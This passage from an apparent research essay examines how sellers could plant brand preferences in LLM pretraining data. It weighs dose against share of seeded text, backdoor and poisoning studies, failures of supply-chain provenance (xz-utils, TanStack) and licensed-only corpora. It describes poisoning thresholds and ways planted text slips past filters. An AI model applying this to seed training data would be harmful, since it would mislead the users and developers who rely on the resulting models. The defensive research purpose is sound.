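| Amount (520,000 tokens) | 10,400 comments in the corpus; 8 million attempts | 10,400 comments in the corpus; 8 million attempts |
| Share (0.001%) | 10,400 comments in the corpus; 8 million attempts | 1.2 million comments in the corpus; 910 million attempts |

To keep the same share of the larger corpus, a seller would have to post about 30 million comments. An average snapshot in Olmo 3's crawl data has 2.4 billion pages, of which about 83 million would have comments. The seller would have to post on more than a third of the pages with comments, which site owners would surely notice. Commercial developers may train on still larger corpora.

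The bicycle brand in the Chinese network published 1,185 articles. If each has 1,000 tokens and all of them enter a corpus of this size, they add about 1.2 million tokens, more than twice the amount that shifted the largest model in the brand experiment. But that is only 0.00002% of the corpus, a fiftieth of the lowest rate in that experiment. The campaign is therefore large enough to shift a model if the effect depends on the number of seeded tokens, but far too small if it depends on their share of the corpus.

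The brand experiment gives some support to the idea that the effect depends on the amount of seeded text rather than its share of the training data. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were trained on similar numbers of seeded tokens, 260,000 and 284,000, although the shares differed tenfold. Before post-training, their preferences shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times as much seeded text in each, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. Another comparison fits less well, because the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points with 600,000 seeded tokens, while the largest model shifted by only 11.2 with 520,000.

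Experiments on memorisation suggest that a text's effect depends on its share of the training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 and 500 billion tokens. For a given number of copies, models with 1 and 8 billion parameters memorised the texts less well in the larger corpus. They also trained smaller models with the inserted texts present only during certain phases of pretraining, and found that models can forget text that no longer appears in training. They recommend putting sensitive data early in training. A developer could likewise train on its less trusted sources first and vetted text last, using the trust tiers without discarding any data.

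Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on invented biographies mixed with web text and found that recall of the biographies rose quickly once they exceeded a critical share of the mix. At a 20% share, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing, even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Larger models had a lower threshold. The researchers attribute the threshold to limited capacity, which a model uses where it improves prediction most, so it may not store rare kinds of facts. However, these models had to learn facts about hundreds of thousands of people, whereas a seller wants a model to learn one slogan.

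*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much worse a model predicts clean text when part of its training data is corrupted. This general damage roughly follows a power law in the poison rate, so here the poisoned share of the data does matter. But the study involved no trigger or preference, and its poison rates were higher than those in attack studies.

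Model size may explain much of the disagreement. Souly and colleagues mostly enlarged the model and the corpus together, as did Graf and colleagues. If a larger model learns more from each planted passage, that could offset the dilution in a larger corpus and make a constant amount of planted text appear to be enough. Hu and colleagues kept the corpus at 100 billion tokens while they enlarged the model, and their backdoor became stronger. Gu and colleagues' lower threshold for larger models also fits this explanation.

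On this account, training a fairly small model on an enormous corpus would dilute the seeded text without the faster learning of a larger model. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 5.93 trillion tokens has about 850 training tokens per parameter, compared with 40 in the brand experiment. But Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller models on half and on twice the usual number of tokens. The 250 documents worked about equally well across that fourfold range, even with model size held fixed. So model size can't be the whole explanation, at least for backdoors.

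### Why a trigger and a preference may scale differently

A trigger is usually a phrase that occurs nowhere else in the corpus, so no amount of added clean text shows the model a different response to it. But a claim about air purifiers competes with other text about air purifiers, and a larger corpus contains more of it.

A toy calculation shows how this could matter. Suppose a corpus has h honest passages that compare two purifiers and divide evenly between them, and a seller adds s passages in favour of Brand A. If the model simply learned the proportions, it would favour Brand A with probability

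(h/2 + s) / (h + s).

With 1,000 honest passages and 250 seeded ones, the result is 60%. If the corpus grows tenfold, to 10,000 honest passages, the same 250 seeded passages produce only 51%, and the seller needs 2,500 to get back to 60%. With a trigger, there are no honest passages, so the result is 100% whatever the size of the corpus. A little-known product is similar because it has few honest passages. If it has only 50, then 250 seeded ones produce 92%.

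If this is roughly right, the effect of seeded text depends on its share of the text about the product, and the size of the whole corpus matters only because honest text about the product tends to grow with it. Makers of obscure goods would then find it easier to influence pretraining than makers of cars or aircraft would. Liu and colleagues' retrieval tests showed the same pattern, with the tools far less likely to repeat planted claims about a widely debated opinion than about invented topics.

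The calculation doesn't fit all the evidence. Wei and colleagues inserted invented biographies, which no other text in the corpus competed with, yet a larger corpus still diluted them. The model may have forgotten them because it saw more unrelated text between copies. Graf and colleagues used famous brands, yet their matched runs show little sign of dilution. Direct comparisons, such as Citroën against Renault on rough roads, may be rare even in a large corpus, or the larger models may have learned fast enough to offset the extra competition.

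In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters a secret response that never appeared in the training data. The planted text made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. They wanted to let the owner of a dataset prove that somebody had trained on it. Their method requires knowledge of the model's design, which a marketing agency is unlikely to have. Still, the result means that somebody could have planted a particular claim even if a search of the corpus doesn't find it.

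### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would keep model size fixed, vary the size of the corpus, and hold constant either the amount or the share of text seeded with brand preferences. For example, researchers could train 1.3-billion-parameter models on 52, 208 and 832 billion tokens. For each corpus, they would train one clean model and one with 520,000 seeded tokens, which is 0.001% of the smallest corpus. For the two larger corpora, they would also train a model with seeded text at that same 0.001% share.

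If the shift depends on the amount of seeded text, the models with 520,000 seeded tokens should all shift by about 11 points before post-training, and those with a constant share should shift more as the corpus grows. If it depends on the share, the models with a constant share should all shift by about 11 points, and the effect of 520,000 tokens should shrink as the corpus grows. A result in between would let developers estimate how quickly dilution reduces the effect.

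Each run should include a famous brand, a little-known one, an invented one and a harmless trigger. The researchers could then see whether competing text explains the difference between triggers and preferences. They should test each model with open-ended requests for product recommendations, both after pretraining and again after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

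A well-funded laboratory could afford this. Graf and colleagues trained a model of this size on 52 billion tokens in about nine hours on four computing nodes. At the same speed, the eight pretraining runs would take about 23 days on those four nodes. Doing each run three times to measure noise would take about ten weeks, plus time for post-training.

Even that would leave a large gap between 1.3 billion parameters and a frontier model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors at different rates in their own large training runs and check which ones last. For commercial seeding, a developer could add articles about several invented products, some in dozens of copies and some in thousands, and ask the finished model to recommend something in each category. Since the products would not exist, any recommendation of them would have to come from the planted text, provided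 the articles never appeared online and the test ran with search off. The developer would also have to train the preference out before release, or the model might recommend the invented products to customers.

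## Where the comparison with software supply chains holds and where it fails

People who argue for signing the data pipeline assume that a training corpus is similar enough to a software project for the same controls to work. In a 2023 blog post, Google's security team compared training a model to a build, the step that turns source code into a finished program, because both turn inputs into an output. The team compared training data to a dependency, a component that a program takes from somebody else. It argued that software and models therefore face the same kinds of attack, and that developers could apply SLSA, the specification that grades software provenance, to training without special extensions.

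The comparison with software supply chains works well for protecting data after a developer has collected it, but poorly for commercial seeding, because a seller who publishes a paid ranking doesn't tamper with anything.

### Builds that are hard to repeat

Google's engineers soon qualified the comparison themselves in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), which still treats training as a software build but lists several differences in practice. Programmers usually keep code in a system that records every change, and colleagues often review a change before accepting it. Dataset curators often clean, copy and extend their data without giving it a new version number, and the data is too large for people to review. At 30 seconds per document, reading the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's final corpus would take about 13,000 years of full-time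 work.

Software builds also tend to follow a script and cost little to repeat. Training often involves improvised steps on several systems, and some training software lets engineers add data to a run in progress.

Better tools can narrow these gaps, as Liu and Sharma's record of every training batch suggests. But *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current approaches cannot efficiently tie attestations about training data to the resulting model. Signing finished models is a more mature practice. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, although *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcing signature checks on downloaded models is still manual.

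Reproducible builds would not help against seeding, even if training were perfectly repeatable. In software, independent groups can build a program from the same source code on their own machines and compare the results, which exposes a build that somebody has tampered with. But if a company had seeded the pretraining data to promote its air purifier, two laboratories that repeated the training run exactly would both get a model that favors that product, and comparing the models would show no problem.

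### Suppliers, tests and repairs

A large program may depend on hundreds of packages. Chaudhuri and colleagues mention Log4j, a component with a serious flaw, which was as many as twelve layers deep in other software. Still, each package has a name and usually a maintainer who wants credit and bug reports. A web crawl contains billions of documents, most of them written by people who have no dealings with the model's developer, and sellers who seed it have good reason to stay anonymous.

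Programmers can test a package against its specification. A compression tool that returns a damaged file has failed, but there is no agreed test for "the best purifier for small rooms". Corpus filters mostly check the form of a text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. One service, Poison Fountain, supplies code with deliberate errors. The paper found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of its code samples, yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code. Other tools trap crawlers in endless generated pages. Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share of this text that passed filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%.

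A seeded preference is harder to detect than malicious code, which usually has to do something observable, such as stealing a password. Google's team acknowledged that inspecting a model cannot show whether somebody has injected bad behaviour.

Engineers who find a malicious package can usually go back to an older version, but Graf and colleagues warn that repairing a model pretrained on poisoned data may require retraining it from scratch.

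An imperfect defence is more useful for a pretraining corpus than for a software supply chain, even though sellers can respond by publishing more. A single malicious package can compromise a whole computer system, so a software defence must stop nearly all of them, whereas a single paid article among billions changes almost nothing. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor, but 100 were not. If a similar threshold applied to brand preferences, a filter that removed 70% of 300 seeded documents would leave 90 and might protect the model.

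### The trusted maintainer of xz-utils

Software also has dishonest suppliers, and the best-known case is xz-utils, a compression tool included in many versions of the Linux operating system. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how an attacker took control of it. In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless improvement, then contributed more useful work over the next two years. Meanwhile, other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Lasse Collin, the volunteer in charge, to hand over control.

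Tan first published an official release in March 2023. In February 2024, Tan added a backdoor that would let an attacker run commands on some servers without logging in. The developer Andres Freund found it about five weeks later, and Debian, a major Linux distribution, went back to an older version the same day.

Tan was an authorised maintainer, so a signature on the release would have been genuine. Provenance might still have helped, because the script that activated the backdoor was in the release package but not in the public source code. Building only from the public source would have left the script out, and Arch Linux switched to this after the discovery. However, xz releases normally contained extra files, so the mismatch was not suspicious in itself. The backdoor's main code was in the public source, disguised as test data.

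A seller could copy the method by running an honest review site for two years, earning a place in a developer's top trust tier, and then selling the first position in its rankings. A one-year waiting period would not stop this. The seller would also have less to hide than Tan did, because a web page is both the source and the release, so a paid ranking leaves no mismatch between the two for a checker to find.

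### Malicious packages with valid provenance

Tan spent more than two years gaining trust, but the attackers who targeted TanStack in May 2026 needed about a day to publish malicious packages with valid provenance. TanStack is a group of JavaScript libraries distributed through the npm registry. Unit 42, a security research group, reports that the attackers published 84 malicious package files in six minutes and describes them as the first malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the name of the AI company Mistral.

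The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automated check ran the proposed code with the project's privileges, and that code planted files in a storage area shared with the official release process. When the release process next ran, the planted files took its temporary identity token from memory and used it to sign and publish the packages. The attestations correctly named the repository and release process.

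Several reports said the packages had reached SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA (2026) replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and that the isolation Level 3 requires would have blocked this attack. Later that month, attackers took over a maintainer's account for @antv, a family of charting libraries. Microsoft (2026) found that their malware could forge SLSA provenance. The security company Snyk explains that such signatures are legitimate because the attackers control the pipeline that produces them.

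The TanStack attestations and the crawl record for the purifier article are both accurate records of harmful content. But the TanStack attackers had to break into a release process, and better isolation would have stopped them. The purifier's maker only has to publish a page, so a Level 3 system has no break-in to prevent.

### What SLSA excludes

The SLSA specification states that it does not address organisations that intentionally produce malicious software. Its example is SpySheriff, a program sold as protection against spyware that was itself malicious. A working draft of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* page says that an attack by the producer "cannot be directly mitigated through SLSA controls". Users have to decide whom to trust. They might consider whether a project has enough active users to notice bad code, or whether the producer has legal or reputational reasons to act honestly,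 but an account with nine followers offers little evidence of either.

The draft lists other gaps that matter for seeding. SLSA does not currently address cases where two trusted people collude to approve a bad change, or where a reviewer approves a harmful change because it looks harmless. A Wikipedia editor who accepts a plausible, well-cited sentence promoting a purifier is fooled in much the same way as that reviewer.

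Treating the web page as a dependency, as Google's team did, doesn't bring it within SLSA's protection either. Version 1.0 put compromised build dependencies out of scope and let producers list dependencies on a best-effort basis, for use in later investigations. In the current version, users still can't infer anything about a product's components from its level. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* explains that requiring every component to reach the same level would force producers to start at the beginning of the supply chain. For a web corpus, that would mean starting with everyone who writes online. The planned Dependency track should help developers assess such components, but it cannot ensure that the people who wrote them are honest.

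SLSA excludes dishonest producers because of how it defines integrity. Source code has integrity if it reflects what its producer intended and nobody has modified it since the producer accepted it. A paid ranking meets that definition, since the text in the corpus is what the seller wanted to put there. Provenance can reveal tampering between the author and the user, but in commercial seeding the author is the dishonest party.

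Chaudhuri and colleagues divide software supply chain problems into attacks, which maliciously alter software before delivery, and vulnerabilities, which are often unintentional flaws. The purifier article fits neither group well because it is deliberate but unaltered.

### The defenders' reply

Advocates can accept all this and still argue that model developers should adopt provenance. SLSA's account of the TanStack attack distinguishes recording what happened from deciding what is acceptable. A developer could use provenance for the record and trust tiers or content filters for the decision.

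They can also point out that software signing started small. When PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, announced support for attestations in 2024, projects had published just over 20,000 attestations. So the tiny amount of signed text on the web today is weak evidence about how much there will be in ten years.

The best example of provenance records helping investigators is the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a Python project. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the first malicious releases came through the project's normal publishing process and carried valid attestations. These records did not prevent the attack, but investigators could tell from them that the malicious code had entered through the source code or the build, which considerably narrowed the search. The attackers then published more releases with an old access token that nobody had cancelled.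 These releases had no attestations, which helped investigators work out how they had been published.

Software defenders can also respond quickly. Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that an outside researcher detected the malicious packages within 20 to 26 minutes. The maintainers marked them as unsafe within the hour, and npm removed the files that evening. Even so, copies can remain available. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* reports that in August 2025 researchers found the xz backdoor in a dozen Debian system images on a public download site. Debian kept them as historical files.

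Provenance seems useful for investigating seeding and assigning blame, but less useful for making it harder. Software attackers have to steal an identity or break into a project that people already trust, so provenance blocks some of the easier routes. A seller can publish under its own account, and the developer's records don't hinder it until somebody exposes it. Removing the seeded data quickly also depends on detecting it quickly, and exposing a seller can take months.

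### Curated datasets, licensed archives and open forums

Software practices transfer best to corpora with few suppliers and fixed versions. Chaudhuri and colleagues similarly consider signatures and provenance well suited to stable, versioned datasets, but think data that changes continuously may need a more specialised approach.

| Source | What transfers from software | What a seller can still do |
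|---|---|---|
| Curated dataset, such as a Wikipedia snapshot | Numbered versions, hashes, signatures and a reviewed history of changes | Make a plausible edit that reviewers accept |
| Licensed archive, such as a newspaper's back issues | A named supplier, signed deliveries and contractual duties | Place an article without telling the publisher who paid for it |
| Open forum | Signed exports and a log of edits and accounts | Post through many accounts that appear independent |

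A licensed archive is the closest match to a commercial software supplier. The SLSA specification suggests that customers make compliance part of a vendor's contract, and a model developer could do the same with a publisher. For example, the licence could require the publisher to label every paid article and refund part of the fee if an audit finds unlabelled ones. Unlike a signature alone, the refund clause would give the publisher a financial reason to look for hidden advertising.

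SLSA's draft tells producers to make sure that nobody controls several accounts with review privileges, so that people can't approve their own code. A software project can do this for a small group of reviewers, but a forum with free registration has little chance of doing it for everyone who posts or votes.

The sources best suited to these practices make up only a small part of a typical corpus. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of the documents available for Olmo 3's corpus, and Common Crawl for 97%. A developer can give curated text extra weight, but web pages still make up most of the final mix.

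### A trial of each practice

No published study seems to have measured how many seeded pages each of these practices removes. Graf and colleagues' HalfLife method is a starting point for measuring this.

Researchers could add three sets of 1,000 pages to an offline copy of a crawl: paid articles from exposed accounts, approved pages whose text somebody had secretly replaced, and honest reviews of similar products. They would then run the pipeline with one practice at a time (hash checks and attestations, publisher credentials, trust tiers, or a promotion classifier) and count how many pages it removed from each set. They would have to choose the trust tiers and train the classifier without using the test accounts, or the results would look too good.

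If the comparison with software fails where SLSA's exclusions suggest, hash checks should catch nearly all the replaced pages and none of the paid articles. If the checks remove none of the 1,000 paid articles, the true removal rate for paid articles is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A substantially higher rate would mean that sellers depend on tampering more than the documented cases suggest.

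The defenders' reply needs a separate test because signing would mainly help after seller accounts are exposed. Two teams could get the same list of half the seller accounts, one with a signed index and the other with only the corpus text. The researchers would measure how long each team took, what share of the listed accounts' articles it removed, including paraphrased copies, and how many legitimate pages it deleted. If the team with the index did no better, the strongest remaining argument for signing as a defence against sellers would fail.

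Outsiders could start with a simpler search, like the one Zhang and colleagues ran for pages from three anti-AI sites whose addresses Reddit users had disclosed. They found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl, and one page from a crawler trap had reached FineWeb, a released training dataset. A similar search of Common Crawl and corpora that keep Chinese text would show how many articles from the Chinese network's accounts they already contain.

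## What it costs to leave out text that cannot be verified

Software practices suit a corpus with a few named suppliers, and a developer could build only that kind. It would include text with a known licence or publisher, such as research papers, court rulings, encyclopedias, old books and newspaper archives under contract, and leave out the rest of the web.

This policy would block most of the commercial seeding that investigators have documented. The 1,985 accounts in the Chinese network could keep publishing, but none of their articles would enter the corpus unless a supplier carried them. Such placements cost more than ordinary posts. If all the text is openly licensed, the developer can also publish the whole corpus so that outsiders can search it for seeded articles.

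A model trained without unverifiable text misses whatever it would have learned from that text. Several groups have trained models under similar restrictions, and their results give some idea of how much a model misses.

### The Common Pile and its Comma models

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. The raw collection is about 7.6 terabytes, nearly two-thirds of it program code. Filtering and deduplication left 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens, about 8% as many as in Olmo 3's final corpus.

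Checking licences took a lot of manual work. People often republish copyrighted work under a licence they have no right to grant, which the researchers call "license laundering". The researchers rejected whole collections for this reason. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices and then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand. The training data ended up with about 6.9 million of these pages, compared with the 9.7 billion pages left in Olmo 3's pipeline after deduplication.

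To compare datasets fairly, the researchers trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each. The table compares the Common Pile's training mix with FineWeb, a well-filtered corpus from the open web.

| Test | What it covers | Common Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | How everyday situations continue | 39.9 | 48.2 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 65.8 | 73.4 |
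| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| ARC | School science | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| MMLU | Academic and professional subjects | 29.5 | 29.1 |
| Average of all seven tests | | 40.8 | 43.7 |

Models trained on the licensed text did as well as models trained on the open web on academic knowledge, but much worse on everyday life. Kandpal and colleagues cite research that found HellaSwag scores depend most on text such as personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports. The Common Pile has little of this text, and news makes up only 0.04% of its training mix. A model trained on this mix would learn from many patents, almost certainly including some for air purifiers, but from very few owners' descriptions of how loud a purifier is in a bedroom.

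The gap persisted in larger models. Comma v0.1-1T has 7 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens. It averaged 54.7 on 11 tests, slightly above five models of the same size that had trained on as much unlicensed text (48.6 to 54.5). But two of those tests measure coding, where Comma was strongest. Without them, it averaged 58.9, about a point below four of the five. It scored 62.6 on HellaSwag, where the others scored 70.3 to 77.6.

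An average loss of one point is small, but these comparisons hold the amount of training constant, and developers of open-web models can train for much longer. Qwen3 8B, which trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3 on the same tests, though part of that lead comes from newer training methods rather than data.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion parameters trained on about 170 billion tokens from the Common Pile. In the paper's tests, TinyComma is the best openly licensed model of its size, but it trails the larger Comma models and the models the paper classes as a copyright risk.

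An open licence also gives limited protection against sellers, because it establishes who may copy a text but not who wrote it or paid for it. About 30% of the Comma training mix comes from places where strangers can write, including Stack Exchange, wikis, and discussions on the programming site GitHub. A seller can post there, or put a Creative Commons notice on its own purifier ranking. A developer who insisted on verified authors would also have to drop these sources, which supply some of the most conversational text in the collection.

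### Apertus and the experiments on opt-outs

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, followed a looser rule for the Swiss model of the same name. They trained on the open web but removed pages whose owners had refused AI crawlers in their robots.txt files. They applied the refusals in force in January 2025 to older crawls as well, so if a site opted out in 2024, they also removed its pages from the 2015 snapshots. The model has versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. They report results close to the best among fully open models on multilingual tests, and in several cases better than models whose developers release only the weights.

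Apertus 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026, according to CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre where it was trained. Its developers trained the smaller of the original models on another 4 trillion tokens and the larger on another 2 trillion, according to *Apertus v1.5 8B*. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, finds that it is closing the gap with its rivals but is still held back by weaknesses on key tasks. Apertus differs from those rivals in budget and methods as well as data, so its weaknesses are poor evidence of how much honouring opt-outs reduces a model's performance.

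*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence from a controlled experiment. The researchers made a second version of FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus filtered for educational value, without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each version.

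On ten tests of general knowledge, the model trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8, and the model trained with them averaged 42.5. This difference is noise and comes entirely from one test, Winogrande. On the other nine, the model trained without the sites scored lower (41.1 against 41.4). When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, another 4% of the tokens, the average was 42.6.

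The loss was larger for specialist knowledge. The researchers took a model that had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the opted-out sites and continued training it on 100 billion more, once with articles from nine medical sites that block crawlers and once without them. Including the articles raised the model's score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0, and on health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. In a shorter run, the biomedical research score did not improve and the health and science score rose by only 0.6 points.

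The models trained without opted-out sites were also worse at facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting false claims written to fool language models. Fan and colleagues think newspaper articles may help a model resist such claims. If so, losing reputable publishers would make a model less informed and easier to influence through seeding.

These results don't show that developers can do without unverifiable text, because the experiment removed 8% of a corpus, much of it from famous publishers, and kept the anonymous remainder. A rule that allowed only traceable text would do nearly the opposite. The researchers also suggest that the model lost so little because other sites repeat the news. Before the filtering, 0.354% of documents shared a long passage with a New York Times article, and afterwards 0.267% did. Many of those copies are on blogs and other sites whose publishers nobody has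 verified, so a developer who honoured opt-outs and also excluded unverifiable pages would lose them along with the originals.

### Reputable sites leave and sellers stay

Opt-outs matter to the problem of seeding partly because reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check classes as unreliable. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites and 9.1% of the misinformation sites shut out at least one AI crawler completely, up from 23% and 4.6% in September 2023. The sites' popularity did not explain the whole difference between the two groups.

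The gap is smaller for blocking in which a site's server refuses to send the page. About a quarter of the sites in each group blocked Anthropic's ClaudeBot this way. The ratings also cover mostly English-language sites and involve human judgement.

Commercial sites, like misinformation sites, are mostly open to AI crawlers. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) examined the million most-visited websites and found that only 4% of shopping sites blocked OpenAI's GPTBot, compared with 34% of news outlets and 55% of news outlets rated highly for factual reporting. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) likewise finds that fewer than 10% of top retailers block AI crawlers. Shops have less reason to block them because they want everyone to read about their products, whereas newspapers sell their articles.

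A short calculation shows what this does to a topic. Suppose reputable outlets wrote 80 of every 100 pages about air purifiers and sellers wrote 20. If 55% of the outlets and 4% of the sellers block the crawler, 36 reputable pages and about 19 promotional ones remain. The sellers' share rises from 20% to 35% without anyone publishing a new page. In general, if a share b of reputable pages and a share c of promotional ones drop out, the odds that a remaining page is promotional grow by a factor of

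(1 − c) / (1 − b),

which is about 2.1 here.

Real corpora have moved somewhat in this direction. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of tokens from sources with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26% between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb. Blocking may not be the only cause. The researchers also looked for a decline in the educational quality of the text but found a slight improvement.

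Newer counts vary widely. In a study reported by Search Engine Journal, 75% of the top British and American news sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a running count of 504 publishers, puts that figure at 41% and finds that about half of its publishers block no AI crawler. The largest count, Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), examined 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. Only 0.7% of the German sites and 3.8% of the Czech ones opted out of AI training. Popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest.

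Most of the web remains open, and the losses are concentrated among well-known sites. The losses are probably larger than they appear, because lists of sites often come from Common Crawl, which can't record a site that blocks it. When Lawenda drew a random sample from the Slovak domain registry instead, 4.3% of sites opted out rather than 2.9%.

### Small sites, smaller languages and anonymous writers

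Many website owners who opt out of AI training do not make that choice themselves. In the Czech Republic, 78% of the opt-outs that Lawenda found came from settings that a platform or hosting company had switched on by default. Most of these came from Shoptet, a platform for online shops that began refusing AI training by default in the late summer of 2026. About 60% of its Czech shops now carry the refusal. When owners have to switch on such a setting themselves, at most 2.1% do.

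Leaving out text that cannot be verified could protect a corpus from some sellers, but not from those that cause the most trouble. It would remove the site of a small shop that describes its purifiers honestly, perhaps without the shop knowing, while an agency that posts on open forums would be unaffected.

Small sites that want to refuse training crawlers may stay open to them because they can't risk losing search traffic. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that more than a third of identified crawler requests come from bots that serve several purposes, so a rule against training can also remove a site from search. These sites have no licence to offer and no signature, so a corpus limited to traceable text would leave them out. It would also leave out pseudonymous forums, which contain much of what is publicly known about how products hold up after two years of use.

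The losses are worse outside English. In *The German Commons*, Gienapp, Schröder and colleagues (2025) drew on 41 sources to assemble the largest openly licensed collection of German text. It has 154.56 billion tokens, a third of what the Common Pile offers after filtering, even though German has far more publishers than most languages. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch project that built a corpus of permissively licensed text but also trained its model on privately licensed material. The developers of a Tamil model used text that software from two other companies had read from scanned pages. The software's terms restrict training on its output, so the developers wrote to both companies for permission. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports that neither had granted it by 26 October 2026.

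Apertus could include 1,811 languages because its multilingual text came from a web crawl. Few of those languages are likely to have enough formal publishers to replace the crawled text. A model trained on little text in a language may also be easier to seed in that language, since the evidence on invented products suggests that planted claims work best where few other claims compete with them.

Some people can't safely sign what they write. Suppose an employee of the purifier company anonymously reveals on a forum that the filters fail after a month. Under a rule that requires verified authors, the corpus would include the company's signed product page but not the employee's warning. The rule would also exclude anonymous posts by patients with stigmatised illnesses and critics of repressive governments. A forum could help by vouching that an account belongs to a real, long-standing member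 without revealing who it is. But somebody would still have to hold the names, and a court or a thief might get them.

### Who can pay for verified text

A developer can pay for reputable text that is no longer on the open web. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, The Times, Bild and Le Monde, among others, allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked those of other AI companies, and they attribute such exceptions to licensing agreements. The consultancy FT Strategies examined 70 large publishers and found that 57 fully blocked at least one AI crawler. Its data on commercial agreements, which it describes as a working set, includes 30 deals for AI or AI search.

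Rich developers can sign many more licensing deals than universities and small companies can. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote the text in a typical pretraining corpus, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. Licensed text also tends to stay private. The GPT-NL project published only the open part of its data, so outsiders cannot search the rest for seeded articles.

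Sellers make this imbalance worse because they give their text away. A developer with no licensing budget gets promotional text for free but can't license the newspapers that might contradict it. If verified text became the accepted standard of safety, a regulator or a large customer might demand it, and only the developers that already lead the market would be able to comply.

Supporters of licensing can reasonably reply that training a frontier model already costs far more than most organisations can spend, so licence fees may not be what stops them from building one. Payment also gives publishers a reason to keep producing good text and to allow crawlers. Deals need not be exclusive, and publishers could license through a shared body, as musicians do with radio stations, and charge small developers less. The Common Pile partly addresses the problem of access, since anyone may use it. About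 half of its text dates from 2020 or later, so the supply is growing.

I​f licensing costs are the main worry, a developer could make the most of a small verified collection by training on it several times.

### Excluding, down-weighting and repeating

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises the earlier research on repetition in pretraining. A few passes over the same text are nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text, and after that the benefit falls off sharply. One formula from that research estimates how much fresh text n passes over U unique tokens are worth:

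E = U × [1 + c(1 − e^(−(n−1)/c))],

where c is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

If a developer has 460 billion verified tokens, as in the Common Pile, and wants to train on 5.93 trillion, as in Olmo 3's corpus, the verified text must be repeated or supplemented. *InfoLaw* (2026) gives the average number of passes over a source as wK/M, where w is the source's share of the mix, K is the total number of training tokens and M is the number of unique tokens in the source. If the developer uses only verified text, w is 1 and the model trains on each token about 12.9 times on average.

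Suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of web text and 0.01% of verified text is seeded. The filter in the last row is the looser promotion classifier from the earlier example, which cuts the seeded share of web text to 0.02%.

| Policy | Worth in fresh tokens | Seeded tokens seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Verified and web text, one pass each | 5.93 trillion | 5.5 billion |
| Verified text only, one pass | 0.46 trillion | 0.05 billion |
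| Verified text only, 12.9 passes | 4.2 trillion | 0.6 billion |
| Verified text four times, web text at a weight of 0.75 | 5.8 trillion | 4.3 billion |
| The same, with a promotion filter on the web text | 5.8 trillion | 1.0 billion |

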